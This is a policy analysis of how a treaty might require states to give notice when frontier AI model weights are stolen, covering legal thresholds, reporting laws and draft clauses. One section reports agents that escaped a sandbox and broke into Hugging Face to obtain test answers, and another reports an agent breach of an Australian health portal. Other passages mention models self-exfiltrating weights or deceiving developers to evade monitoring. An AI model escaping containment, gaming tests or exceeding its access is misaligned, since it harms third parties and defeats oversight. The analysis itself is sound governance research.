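A numerical threshold would be the easiest standard to apply, but also the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a treaty required notice of any leak with at least 5 months of lead remaining. On the evidence above, the same theft could meet or miss that threshold depending on whether the official used public or private tests, and a company that wanted to avoid a notice could choose the test that helped it. A treaty could name the tests in an annex, but tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5, so that test is no longer useful for comparing them.

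To rank a leaked model with its safeguards off, an official needs to decide only whether it is less capable in a dangerous field than the best open model, between the best open and best closed models, or level with the best closed models. New tests can replace old ones without changing the question, and outsiders can check the reference models, though not always the leaked one. The ranking can be wrong near the boundaries, but most leaks will probably not be near them. The ranking does not account for the holder's aims, another state's defences, or harm done before the leak is discovered.

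Some factors have to remain matters of judgement, which brings back Italy's objection that the source state judges its own case. The safest arrangement is to treat a leak as significant whenever the model ranks above the best open one, and to use judgement only to add cases, such as an older model in the hands of a group known to attack power grids. This rule would count some leaks as significant that turn out to harm nobody, but it would also stop a government from justifying its failure to warn with optimistic assumptions about a thief it has not identified.

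## Deciding to notify before any harm is visible

If a country's developers rank their models in advance, an official can quickly tell whether the theft of one would matter abroad, but may still not know whether a theft has happened. Suppose a security team finds a night-time login from an engineer's account and 400 gigabytes of outgoing traffic. That could be a thief, or the engineer moving files to a new data centre. Article 1 allows some doubt about both the release and its effects, but less about the release.

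### Three degrees of doubt

Under Article 1, a release that has not yet happened must be "likely to occur", but it is enough that it "may" cross a border and "could" be significant for another state. In ordinary use, "likely" means roughly more probable than not, while "may" and "could" include much smaller chances, perhaps a few percent. The convention gives no numbers, so a government that wanted to stay silent could read all three words more strictly.

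In hypothetical case A, there is a 60 percent chance that a mid-ranking model has left the developer's systems and, if a copy has leaked, a 10 percent chance that it would matter in another state. In hypothetical case B, there is a 10 percent chance that the developer's strongest model has left and, if a copy has leaked, an 80 percent chance that it would matter in another state. Either file could cross a border, so that condition does not distinguish the two cases.

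| How an official reads the conditions | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| As written: the release must be likely, significance only possible | Notify | Stay silent |
| Both must be likely | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Both need only be possible | Notify | Notify |

The chance that a model has leaked and will matter abroad is 6 percent in case A (0.6 × 0.1) and 8 percent in case B (0.1 × 0.8). The 1986 wording requires notice in case A but not in case B, even though the danger is greater in case B.

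For reactors, it made sense to require more certainty about the release than about its effects abroad. Staff can see whether cooling has failed and judge whether a release is coming, while the effects abroad depend on the weather. With model weights, the developer can assess the model's abilities months before any leak, but it is hard to tell whether a copy got out.

The phrase "likely to occur" also refers to future events, but a suspected theft would usually have happened already. Article 1 covers a release that "occurs", but sets no standard of proof for one that may already have happened. A government could argue that it need not notify anyone until it is sure a release has happened, or it could apply "likely" to past releases as well. A drafter should state which standard of proof applies.

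The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm offer a better standard for this decision. They define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a small chance that the strongest model's weights have leaked could be enough to justify notification.

### When a warning is worth sending

How small a chance is enough depends on what a warning gains and what a false alarm costs. Suppose that a country's developers find 20 suspected thefts a year, of which 2 are real, and that all the models involved rank above the best open one. A timely warning of a real theft is worth 50 units to other states, which can repair their systems and look for intrusions. A false alarm costs 2 units, mostly in officials' time. If *p* is the probability that a suspicion is real, notifying is worthwhile when

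50*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/52, or about 4 percent.

If the source state cannot tell the 20 suspicions apart, each has a 10 percent chance of being real, and the state should notify all of them. It gains 2 × 50 units and loses 18 × 2, for a net gain of 64. Under a "more likely than not" rule it would send no notices, because no suspicion reaches 50 percent, and other states would not learn of the two real thefts.

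Investigators can usually tell a strong suspicion from a weak one, so a more realistic version sorts them.

| Number of suspicions | Chance that each is real | Real thefts expected | Net gain from notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | −9.6 |

The best policy is to notify the first ten, for a net gain of 73.6 units. Notifying all 20 still gains 64 units. The "more likely than not" rule again leads to no notifications, although the expected number of real thefts is the same.

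All these figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If a timely warning does *B* units of good and a false alarm does *C* units of harm, the threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a false alarm did 10 units of harm, the threshold would be about 17 percent, and six of the suspicions above would still warrant a notice. The threshold reaches 50 percent only when a false alarm does as much harm as a timely warning does good, so a "more likely than not" rule for leaks makes sense only if the two are roughly equal.

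A source state may apply a 50 percent threshold without believing it is the right one, because the benefits of notifying go mainly to other countries. If only 2 of the 50 units of benefit go to the source state, its own threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. A government that judges its own case will therefore tend to require more proof than its neighbours would want, even if it is honest about the evidence.

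### Whether to wait for the investigation

Investigation raises confidence but takes time. Suppose two weeks of forensic work would settle every case, so that the source state sends two notices and no false alarms. If a warning two weeks late is worth half as much, waiting yields 50 units, while reporting all 20 suspicions immediately yields 64. Waiting is better only if the late warning keeps more than 64 percent of its value.

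If the stolen model had a 5-month lead over open models, two weeks would use up about a tenth of it, and waiting would be the better choice, with 90 units. But a thief who had prepared a list of targets could attack within days, and the source state seldom knows which kind of thief it faces. Some cases are also never resolved, such as a folder that was open for a week without logs. Taking a few days to rule out an engineer's mistake seems justified, but an open-ended inquiry does not. The source state can also send a short notice first and withdraw it later.

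### How the source state learns of a leak

| Stage | What the developer sees | What other states see |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gathers the files inside the network | Unusual access, if it keeps logs and reads them | Nothing |
| The files leave | Outgoing traffic, often noticed later | Nothing |
| The holder runs the copy in secret | Nothing | Perhaps attacks, with nothing to connect them to the model |
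| Somebody posts the file | The post | The post |

Monitors abroad can detect a radioactive plume but not a secret copy of model weights. If the weights are posted publicly, a notice adds little beyond confirming that the file is genuine, because everyone can already see the posting.

If model weights are stolen secretly, the source state will most likely learn of the theft from the developer. The state's intelligence service might see the files while watching a foreign hacking group. A cloud company might notice the traffic, or the thief might demand a ransom. A foreign government might investigate an attack and find the weights on a seized server. The source state can't count on any of these, so the timing of an international notice depends mainly on when the developer tells its government.

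Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". The developer sees the dangerous event but cannot assess the later harm, and those who could assess it cannot see the event. They add that developers have the least incentive to report, and conclude that reporting has to be mandatory.

### What domestic laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has hurt nobody is not reportable under that heading. The quotations come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation. The other two laws also seem, on a quick reading, to cover stolen weights.

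The other headings rarely help before harm is visible. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Another covers loss of control that causes death or injury. The last applies even without harm, but only when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report at once if a model secretly copied out its own weights, but would not have to if a foreign spy copied the same file.

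California allows 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. On a strict reading, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to a theft of model weights until somebody is hurt, because the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident before then.

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same harm condition, but the deadline is shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The section does not state which date governs if they differ, and a company that is slow to make a determination would have more time under the first. Illinois has the same harm condition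 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, but uses only the reasonable-belief date.

These improve on California by requiring less certainty from a developer. A developer in New York may report on a reasonable belief, but it must still believe that a theft has led to death or injury.

All three laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model trained with fewer would fall outside the duty even if it were unusually good at attacking computers.

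### Why summaries of these laws mislead

Commentators often describe the theft provision as wider or narrower than it is. The whistleblower part of SB 53 contains a second definition of a critical safety incident, which adds "damage to, or loss of, property" and mainly affects which employees the law protects. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes this wording when describing the reporting duty, and Gomez and colleagues also cite it. Under this wording, a company could regard the stolen weights themselves as lost property, in which case almost every theft would count as a critical safety incident.

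Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) omits deception, one of the four kinds of incident, and says the duty applies only to large developers. The statute puts the duty on every frontier developer, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face the civil penalty. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever developers reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred. A reader without the statutory definition could easily take "safety incident" to include a theft that causes no harm.

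Sources also disagree about when Illinois's law takes effect. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect a year earlier, and only the duties on safety frameworks and audits wait until 2028. The Act's text supports the second account, since it applies the 2028 date to those duties and not to incident reports.

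### The European exception

The European Union comes closest to an event-based rule for stolen weights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's Code of Practice covers this duty, but its draft guidance on incidents does not. Companies may follow the code or show compliance another way. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

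Measure 9.3 of the code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Signatories must also report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. The glossary defines exfiltration as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing or transferring the weights from secure storage. An intruder who opened the files would apparently meet this definition even before sending them anywhere.

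The code sets deadlines for reporting "serious incidents", and its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that a theft with no known victim isn't a serious incident, so no deadline ever starts. The measure also applies when "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, which is an odd way to describe a model that was only stolen. But the mention of exfiltration would have little effect if plain theft were excluded, so the code is probably meant to cover it. A cautious company would report within five days, but a reluctant one could argue that it doesn't have to.

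A hypothetical case shows how long the harm condition can delay notification. Suppose all four regimes are in force in 2027 and apply to a developer that detects a theft of its model weights on 4 March. In August the thief uses the model to attack a hospital network, and a patient dies. Investigators trace the attack to the stolen copy, and the developer learns this on 10 September.

| Rule | Theft without harm | Deadline | Report due in the example |
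|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not reportable | 15 days from discovery | 25 September |
| New York RAISE Act | Not reportable | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 13 September |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not reportable | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 13 September |
| EU AI Act with its code | Probably reportable | 5 days from awareness, including suspicion | 9 March |

The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline matters little compared with the six months that pass in this example before a death triggers either one. The American laws could do even worse in practice, because investigators will often be unable to tell which model an attacker used, and without that link the developer would have nothing to report.

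Even a prompt report may not reach the government that would have to notify other countries. The receiving offices in California, New York and Illinois may pass reports to other authorities, including the federal government, but have no duty to do so. The California and Illinois offices must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A treaty on leaked weights would therefore need domestic rules to get reports to the national government, which could otherwise truthfully say it had not been told of a leak.

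### Testing escalation rules on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues proposed a possible version of such a rule and tried it on ten incidents. Their framework has eight questions for each incident, in order: whether AI was a causal factor; whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use; whether it is on a short list for immediate escalation; whether it forms a pattern with earlier incidents; what kind of harm it caused and how severe; whether containing it needs international coordination; whether it did irreversible harm across borders; and whether it was a near miss with lessons for others. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident internationally, send a lesser alert, or discard the case.

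Stolen weights are on a short list of events that are escalated whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, along with help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and loss of the developer's control. The list is modelled on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require notice of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify escalating before harm is confirmed by three conditions: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and the resulting harm.

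A leak always meets the last of these but not always the second, since a thief who takes a model weaker than one anyone can download for free has gained almost nothing. Ranking the leaked model against open ones would supply the missing test and make the comparison with smallpox closer.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) applied a framework for escalating AI incidents to ten cases. Five escalated, two led to an alert and three led to neither. The framework worked well on sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but had more trouble with harms that build up gradually, such as fake sexual images made by many uncoordinated users. Gomez and Machado found that most criteria in SB 53 and the AI Act apply only after harm has occurred, which is too late for events like weight theft. They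 argue that under such rules, these incidents will typically escalate only after severe, irreversible harm has spread.

None of the ten incidents was a leak of weights, so the immediate trigger for weights rests on argument and the health precedent, not on a trial. A leak might have exposed a problem at the first question. The framework discards cases without AI causation before it reaches the short list, and when someone steals model weights, AI is the thing stolen and not obviously a cause. An official who applied the published summary literally could therefore discard the case the trigger was written for. The team surely didn't intend that, and the companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, is the natural place to clarify it because it describes the criteria more fully.

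Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the study has other limits. Ten cases cannot represent every risk, and different assessors might classify the same case differently. The finding about late reporting depends less on the sample, because anyone can check it against the statutes.

### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents that year show how reporting works when a developer's AI agents break into somebody else's systems. Neither was a leak of weights.

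On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyber attacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

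Arnold and Llerena conclude that the three state laws arguably required no report. Nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited, so only the provision on deception could have applied. The agents had evaded restrictions, but it was debatable whether they had deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. To answer either question, an official would need the details that a report is meant to supply. Arnold and Llerena therefore want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even without harm.

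Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the European AI Office about the breach. Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

In the other case, the government concerned took much longer to find out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

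The delay was about three months, even though the affected system belonged to the country concerned and could have held traces of the intrusion. A secretly copied file would leave no traces in any other country. If a stolen model were four months ahead of open ones, a similar delay would use up most of the time in which a warning could help.

The Australian reaction also suggests that governments care about more than the size of the effect. Under an effect test, a source state could have treated minor consequences as insignificant and stayed silent. The Australian government evidently wanted to know anyway, perhaps because it could not judge whether the effects were minor until it knew about the breach. This is one government's response to one breach, but it is hard to think of a government that would have preferred not to know.

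### The case against early notice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the industry's objections. The forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

One concern is that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones. With the invented figures, sending notices for all 20 suspicions produces 18 false alarms, which do 36 units of harm, and two real warnings, which bring 100 units of benefit if recipients act on them. If repeated false alarms lead recipients to ignore most notices, the benefit shrinks, and the scheme does more harm than good once they act on fewer than 36 percent. Dropping the ten weakest suspicions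 cuts the expected false alarms to about eight and lowers that threshold to about 18 percent.

Any foreign ministry could read twenty notices a year. The risk of too many notices is greater if "suspicion" includes every odd login, since a large company may see thousands. The duty should therefore begin only when investigators have specific evidence that someone reached the weights without permission. The forum asks for definitions precise enough for companies to apply consistently, and "an unauthorised person obtained the weights" is more precise than any test that depends on harm abroad.

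The forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. That is a good reason to require little information in the first notice but a weak reason to delay it. The European code already lets companies record that some information is not yet available, and the American laws allow amended reports.

A more serious worry is that companies will stop looking for thefts. If the duty starts with discovery, a company that monitors its network carefully will report more thefts than one that doesn't, and will look worse. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that depend on risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. The forum adds that companies will share less information with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty.

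This could do more damage than alarm fatigue. Suppose a reporting duty led companies to halve their monitoring and so find only one of the two real thefts. Other states would lose one warning, and the developer would lose the chance to cut off an intruder partway through a slow transfer, which is more valuable than any later notice.

New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief standard prevents a company from postponing the deadline by refusing to reach a formal conclusion, at least if New York's earlier date governs. To reach a company that never collects the facts, a law has to require monitoring. SB 53 does this only in part. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and can be penalized for not following that plan, but they write it themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts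 as large. A company that feared losing customers over a theft might accept that risk.

Requiring companies to keep access and transfer logs for the weights, and to let an outside auditor check them, would remove much of the advantage of not looking for thefts. Without this requirement, the 4 percent threshold applies only to thefts that companies find through voluntary checks. Complete logs would also reduce false alarms, because a company that has them can often show within hours that the weights never left its systems.

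## Five ways to word the trigger, tested on six cases

Domestic rules can alert a government to a suspected theft of weights, but a treaty has to specify when that government must warn others. The trigger can be effects abroad (as in the 1986 Convention), the theft itself, or emergency measures at home. Notification can also come in two steps or be optional. Applying each version to the same six cases shows where they differ.

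### The six cases

Suppose a developer in the source state has an unreleased model that leads open models by 8 months in cyber attack.

| Case | What happens | Would other governments need a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copy | A rival state's intelligence service copies the model and keeps it to itself | Yes |
| Public post | Somebody posts the same model's files for anyone to download | Yes, mainly to confirm that the files are genuine |
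| Weak model | An employee leaks an older model that is less capable than several open ones | No |
| Stopped theft | The developer cuts off an intruder who has copied a third of the files | No, though other developers could learn from it |
| Distillation | A foreign company trains its own model on the answers to millions of questions | Doubtful |
| Agent attack | One of the developer's AI agents breaks into a hospital network abroad, but no weights leave | Yes, at least the country attacked |

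The agent attack resembles the Medicare portal breach, which Australia learned about three months late, so the attacked government clearly has an interest in a warning. Distillation is harder to classify.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies against US ones. WaterISAC's summary for water utilities, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists the companies that the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies allege that Chinese companies spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. They also infer from the scale of this activity since 2024 that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial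 policy for AI. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

On this account the companies got a great many answers but never the weights. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copiers cannot reproduce an American model's full capabilities but can deliberately strip the safeguards from the models they build. An emergency notice would probably add little, although other governments might like to know that a cheap imitation without safeguards was coming. The imitation takes time to build, and several of the six companies publish their weights, so anyone can test the result.

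### Five draft clauses

- A, effects abroad: "If an accident at a developer under a Party's jurisdiction releases model weights, or is likely to, and the weights have crossed or may cross an international border and could be of safety significance for another State, that Party shall forthwith notify the States that are or may be affected."
- B, listed thefts: "A Party shall notify all other Parties within 72 hours of confirming that somebody has taken a usable copy of the weights of a listed model, without permission, from a developer under its jurisdiction."
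- C, measures at home: "A Party that takes emergency measures to protect its own population or essential services because of a loss of model weights shall at once notify all other Parties of the measures and the reason for them."
- D, alert then notice: "A Party with specific evidence that somebody may have taken the weights of a listed model, without permission, from a developer under its jurisdiction shall alert all other Parties within 24 hours, and within 30 days of the alert shall either withdraw it or send a notice assessing the effects abroad."
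- E, optional: "A Party may notify any other Party of a loss of model weights that it considers relevant to that Party's safety."

For clauses B and D, an annex would define a listed model as any model that, with its safeguards off, outperforms the best lawfully published open-weight model at cyberattacks or at helping to make biological or chemical weapons.

| Case | A: effects abroad | B: listed thefts | C: measures at home | D: alert, then notice | E: optional |
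|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret copy | Yes on paper, but easy to avoid | Yes, once confirmed | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
| Public post | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Likely |
| Weak model | Probably not | No | Only after a public scare | No | Unlikely |
| Stopped theft | Arguably, while the copying is under way | No | Only if the government orders precautions | Perhaps an alert, later withdrawn | Unlikely |
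| Distillation | No | No | No | No | Possible |
| Agent attack | No | No | No | No | Possible |

### Clause A: the 1986 wording

Clause A needs no list, so nobody has to update it as models improve. More than 130 states already accept the same structure for reactors, which should make the clause easier to negotiate.

The United States has proposed something of this type to China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a proposed "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The trigger is a possible effect, as in Article 1, but "national security" is even looser than "radiological safety significance", and each government decides for itself what the phrase covers. The proposal has not become a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,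 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit that month without a formal AI agreement.

Clause A is most likely to fail in the secret-copy case. A government reluctant to notify could argue that a theft is not an "accident", or that the thief only wants to study the technology, so no third state is at risk. Both arguments are weak, but nobody abroad would have the evidence to refute them.

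The clause can also produce needless notices. During the stopped theft, a release was arguably "likely to occur" for as long as the intruder had access, and the source state must notify "forthwith". A government that followed the text closely would send a notice about a theft that produced nothing usable. The weak model could also lead to a needless notice, because the clause doesn't require officials to compare the leaked model with models that anyone can download.

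A drafter might replace "significance" with numerical thresholds, but these would measure only effects that have already happened. Gomez and colleagues point to the European Union's rules for financial firms, which grade computer failures by measurable effects. Their thresholds include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration above 24 hours, losses above €100,000, and effects in at least two member states. If someone secretly copied a model's weights, all of these measures could stay at zero for months, so the clause would fail when a warning was most useful.

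### Clause B: a list of models whose theft always counts

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations use a list as a trigger for reporting. A state must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). One case of any of these is so unusual, and so dangerous if it spreads, that the state doesn't have to forecast its effects before reporting it.

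For most other outbreaks, the regulations use a test based on effects. Officials ask whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of the assessment.

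For stolen weights, this test would give nearly the same result as a list in an annex, but officials would have to answer four questions to get it. The test needs two yes answers, and the theft of a leading model would supply both because it always carries a risk of international spread and is plainly unusual.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, contains the AI proposal closest to clause B. It suggests a common definition of a critical AI safety incident that could include unauthorised exfiltration of weights, with a reporting window of about 72 hours. Companies would have to report, so a treaty would still have to oblige states to pass the reports on. The article also says California's law requires reports of stolen weights, but it doesn't mention the law's harm condition.

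The same article describes a rough agreement between governments on which models are the most powerful. South Korea's law and a Chinese technical framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The think tank Strategic Foresight Group argues for an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Computing power alone would be a poor basis for the annex. Like the American laws, it would leave out an unusually good attack model trained with less computing power, and it would include the weak model if its developer had used 10²⁶ operations. Requiring those abilities as well would remove the weak model but still leave out the attack model, so a ranking in each dangerous field seems better.

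A list of models also goes out of date, as DeepSeek's tiers do, whereas smallpox will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine a framework convention on AI, a treaty whose parties first agree on general duties and later specify them in protocols. They prefer a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. A protocol could contain the annex, but states would struggle to renegotiate it every few months. If the annex sets a rule of comparison, only the reference scores need updating, and a technical body could publish those.

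Long draft treaties have mostly aimed to stop states from building dangerous models, so warning about a stolen one is secondary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have each party prohibit the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. *Article IV* of the second draft is still relevant. Under it, an international agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform all the parties. This is closest to an event-based trigger, but the agency decides whether the event has happened, which would remove Italy's objection that states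 judge their own cases. An agency can do that for training runs that governments have declared to it, but it would be hard to do for thefts, which only the developer can see.

Clause B handles the first four cases correctly, though it has a weakness in the secret copy, because "confirming" a theft by a competent intelligence service can take months and sometimes never happens. The clause produces few needless notices, mainly for thefts in which the police recover the only copy after the notice has gone out and for models whose lead over open ones is too small to matter.

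### Clause C: emergency measures at home

The European Community's Decision 87/600 is the working example of clause C, and no AI proposal of 2025 or 2026 seems to have copied it. Its main advantage would also apply to leaks of model weights, since a government could hardly call a leak trivial while telling hospitals to disconnect their systems.

Clause C is hard to apply because a leak of weights has no clear counterpart to an evacuation. If somebody posted the leading model publicly, the government might order ministries and power companies to install security updates within days, which would probably count as an emergency measure. If a thief copied the model secretly, the government would more likely tighten access at the developer and ask its intelligence services to find out what the thief was doing. Neither step protects the public directly, so clause C would require no notice. A drafter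 could widen "emergency measures" to include any government order to a developer because of the leak, but a government that wanted to avoid giving notice could make a request instead.

Using one country's response as evidence of another's risk also creates a problem that better drafting cannot fix. After a reactor accident, the people nearest the plant usually face the greatest danger, so the source state's measures are a reasonable sign of danger next door. After a leak of model weights, the source state may be among the best defended in the world, because the companies that build the strongest models are based there and help protect its systems. It may need no emergency measures while a poorer country's hospitals are exposed.

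Needless notices under clause C come from public alarm. If the press reported the weak model's leak as a catastrophe, a nervous government might order precautions, and it would then have to give notice of a leak that gave the file's holder nothing new. After the stopped theft, a government might sensibly order all developers to take their weight servers offline for a week, and that order would also require a notice.

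### Clause D: an alert first, the effects later

The 1986 convention already separates a quick notice from fuller information, but the source state must judge the effects before either is due. Clause D moves that judgement from the trigger to the second message, so the official on duty only has to check whether there is specific evidence of a theft and whether the model is on the list.

To see what this gains, suppose the rival state copies the model on 1 March, the developer notices suspicious traffic on 10 May, and its investigators confirm the theft on 7 June. The 8-month lead runs out on 1 November.

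| Clause | First notice | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any time from 10 May, or never | 175 days at most |
| B | By 10 June | 144 days |
| C | Probably none | – |
| D | By 11 May | 174 days |
| E | When the government chooses, if at all | – |

Clause D gives other governments 30 more days of warning than clause B, about a sixth of the time left when the developer noticed the traffic. Its second message is due on 10 June, the same day as clause B's only message, so sending an alert first causes no delay. If investigators never confirm the theft, clause D still requires the source state to say what it knows after 30 days, while clause B requires no message.

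The European Union's code for AI developers uses stages of this kind. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code covers companies reporting to a regulator, not states notifying one another, but a treaty could use the same schedule.

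The obvious drawback is false alarms. After the stopped theft, a developer without complete logs would probably cause an alert that its government withdraws a week later. The withdrawal limits the damage because other governments can stand their teams down, but the company will already have been disrupted. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025, notes that reporting duties can overlook near misses and early warning signs, or create excessive noise. One of its recommendations is to require reports of severe incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels. Under that approach, a developer that stopped a theft could tell other developers how the intruder got in, and no government would have to send anything.

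A government could also send the alert and never follow up. The clause would be stronger if other parties could treat an alert as confirmed if it was not withdrawn within the 30 days. The second message has the same defect as clause A, because the source state can understate the effects abroad, but by then every other government has the warning and can make its own assessment.

### Clause E: voluntary notice

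This wording is the closest to what exists. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written at the end of November, says that companies decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their controls, and that governments are demanding change. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly American policy moved in October. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, which sounds like an event-based trigger. Days later it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for this, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

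Most proposals for arrangements between governments are voluntary too. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose a channel with no enforceable commitments, run by civilian agencies. They argue that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements, and that a voluntary channel that requires little of either government leaves little to bargain over as long as both sides think they benefit. They want both governments to use it routinely so that it works in an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that would first develop shared definitions and, among other things, set up procedures for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. They model it on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

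Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that talks may produce something even looser. It notes that in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two countries could make similar parallel statements about leaked weights, much like the weapon states' promises that accompanied Article 3 in 1986.

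Karson and Koh's proposal treats the first two cases differently. It covers theft by third parties, giving the example of non-state actors stealing a leading model's weights, which then spread around the world. It excludes clearly adversarial incidents that one government attributes to another. The exclusion is reasonable for a channel meant to keep working when relations are bad, but the channel would not cover the secret copy once the source state had identified the thief. Before that, nobody would know whether the exclusion applied. Their definition of an incident also requires danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The public post might qualify, but a secret copy that has not yet hurt anyone probably would not.

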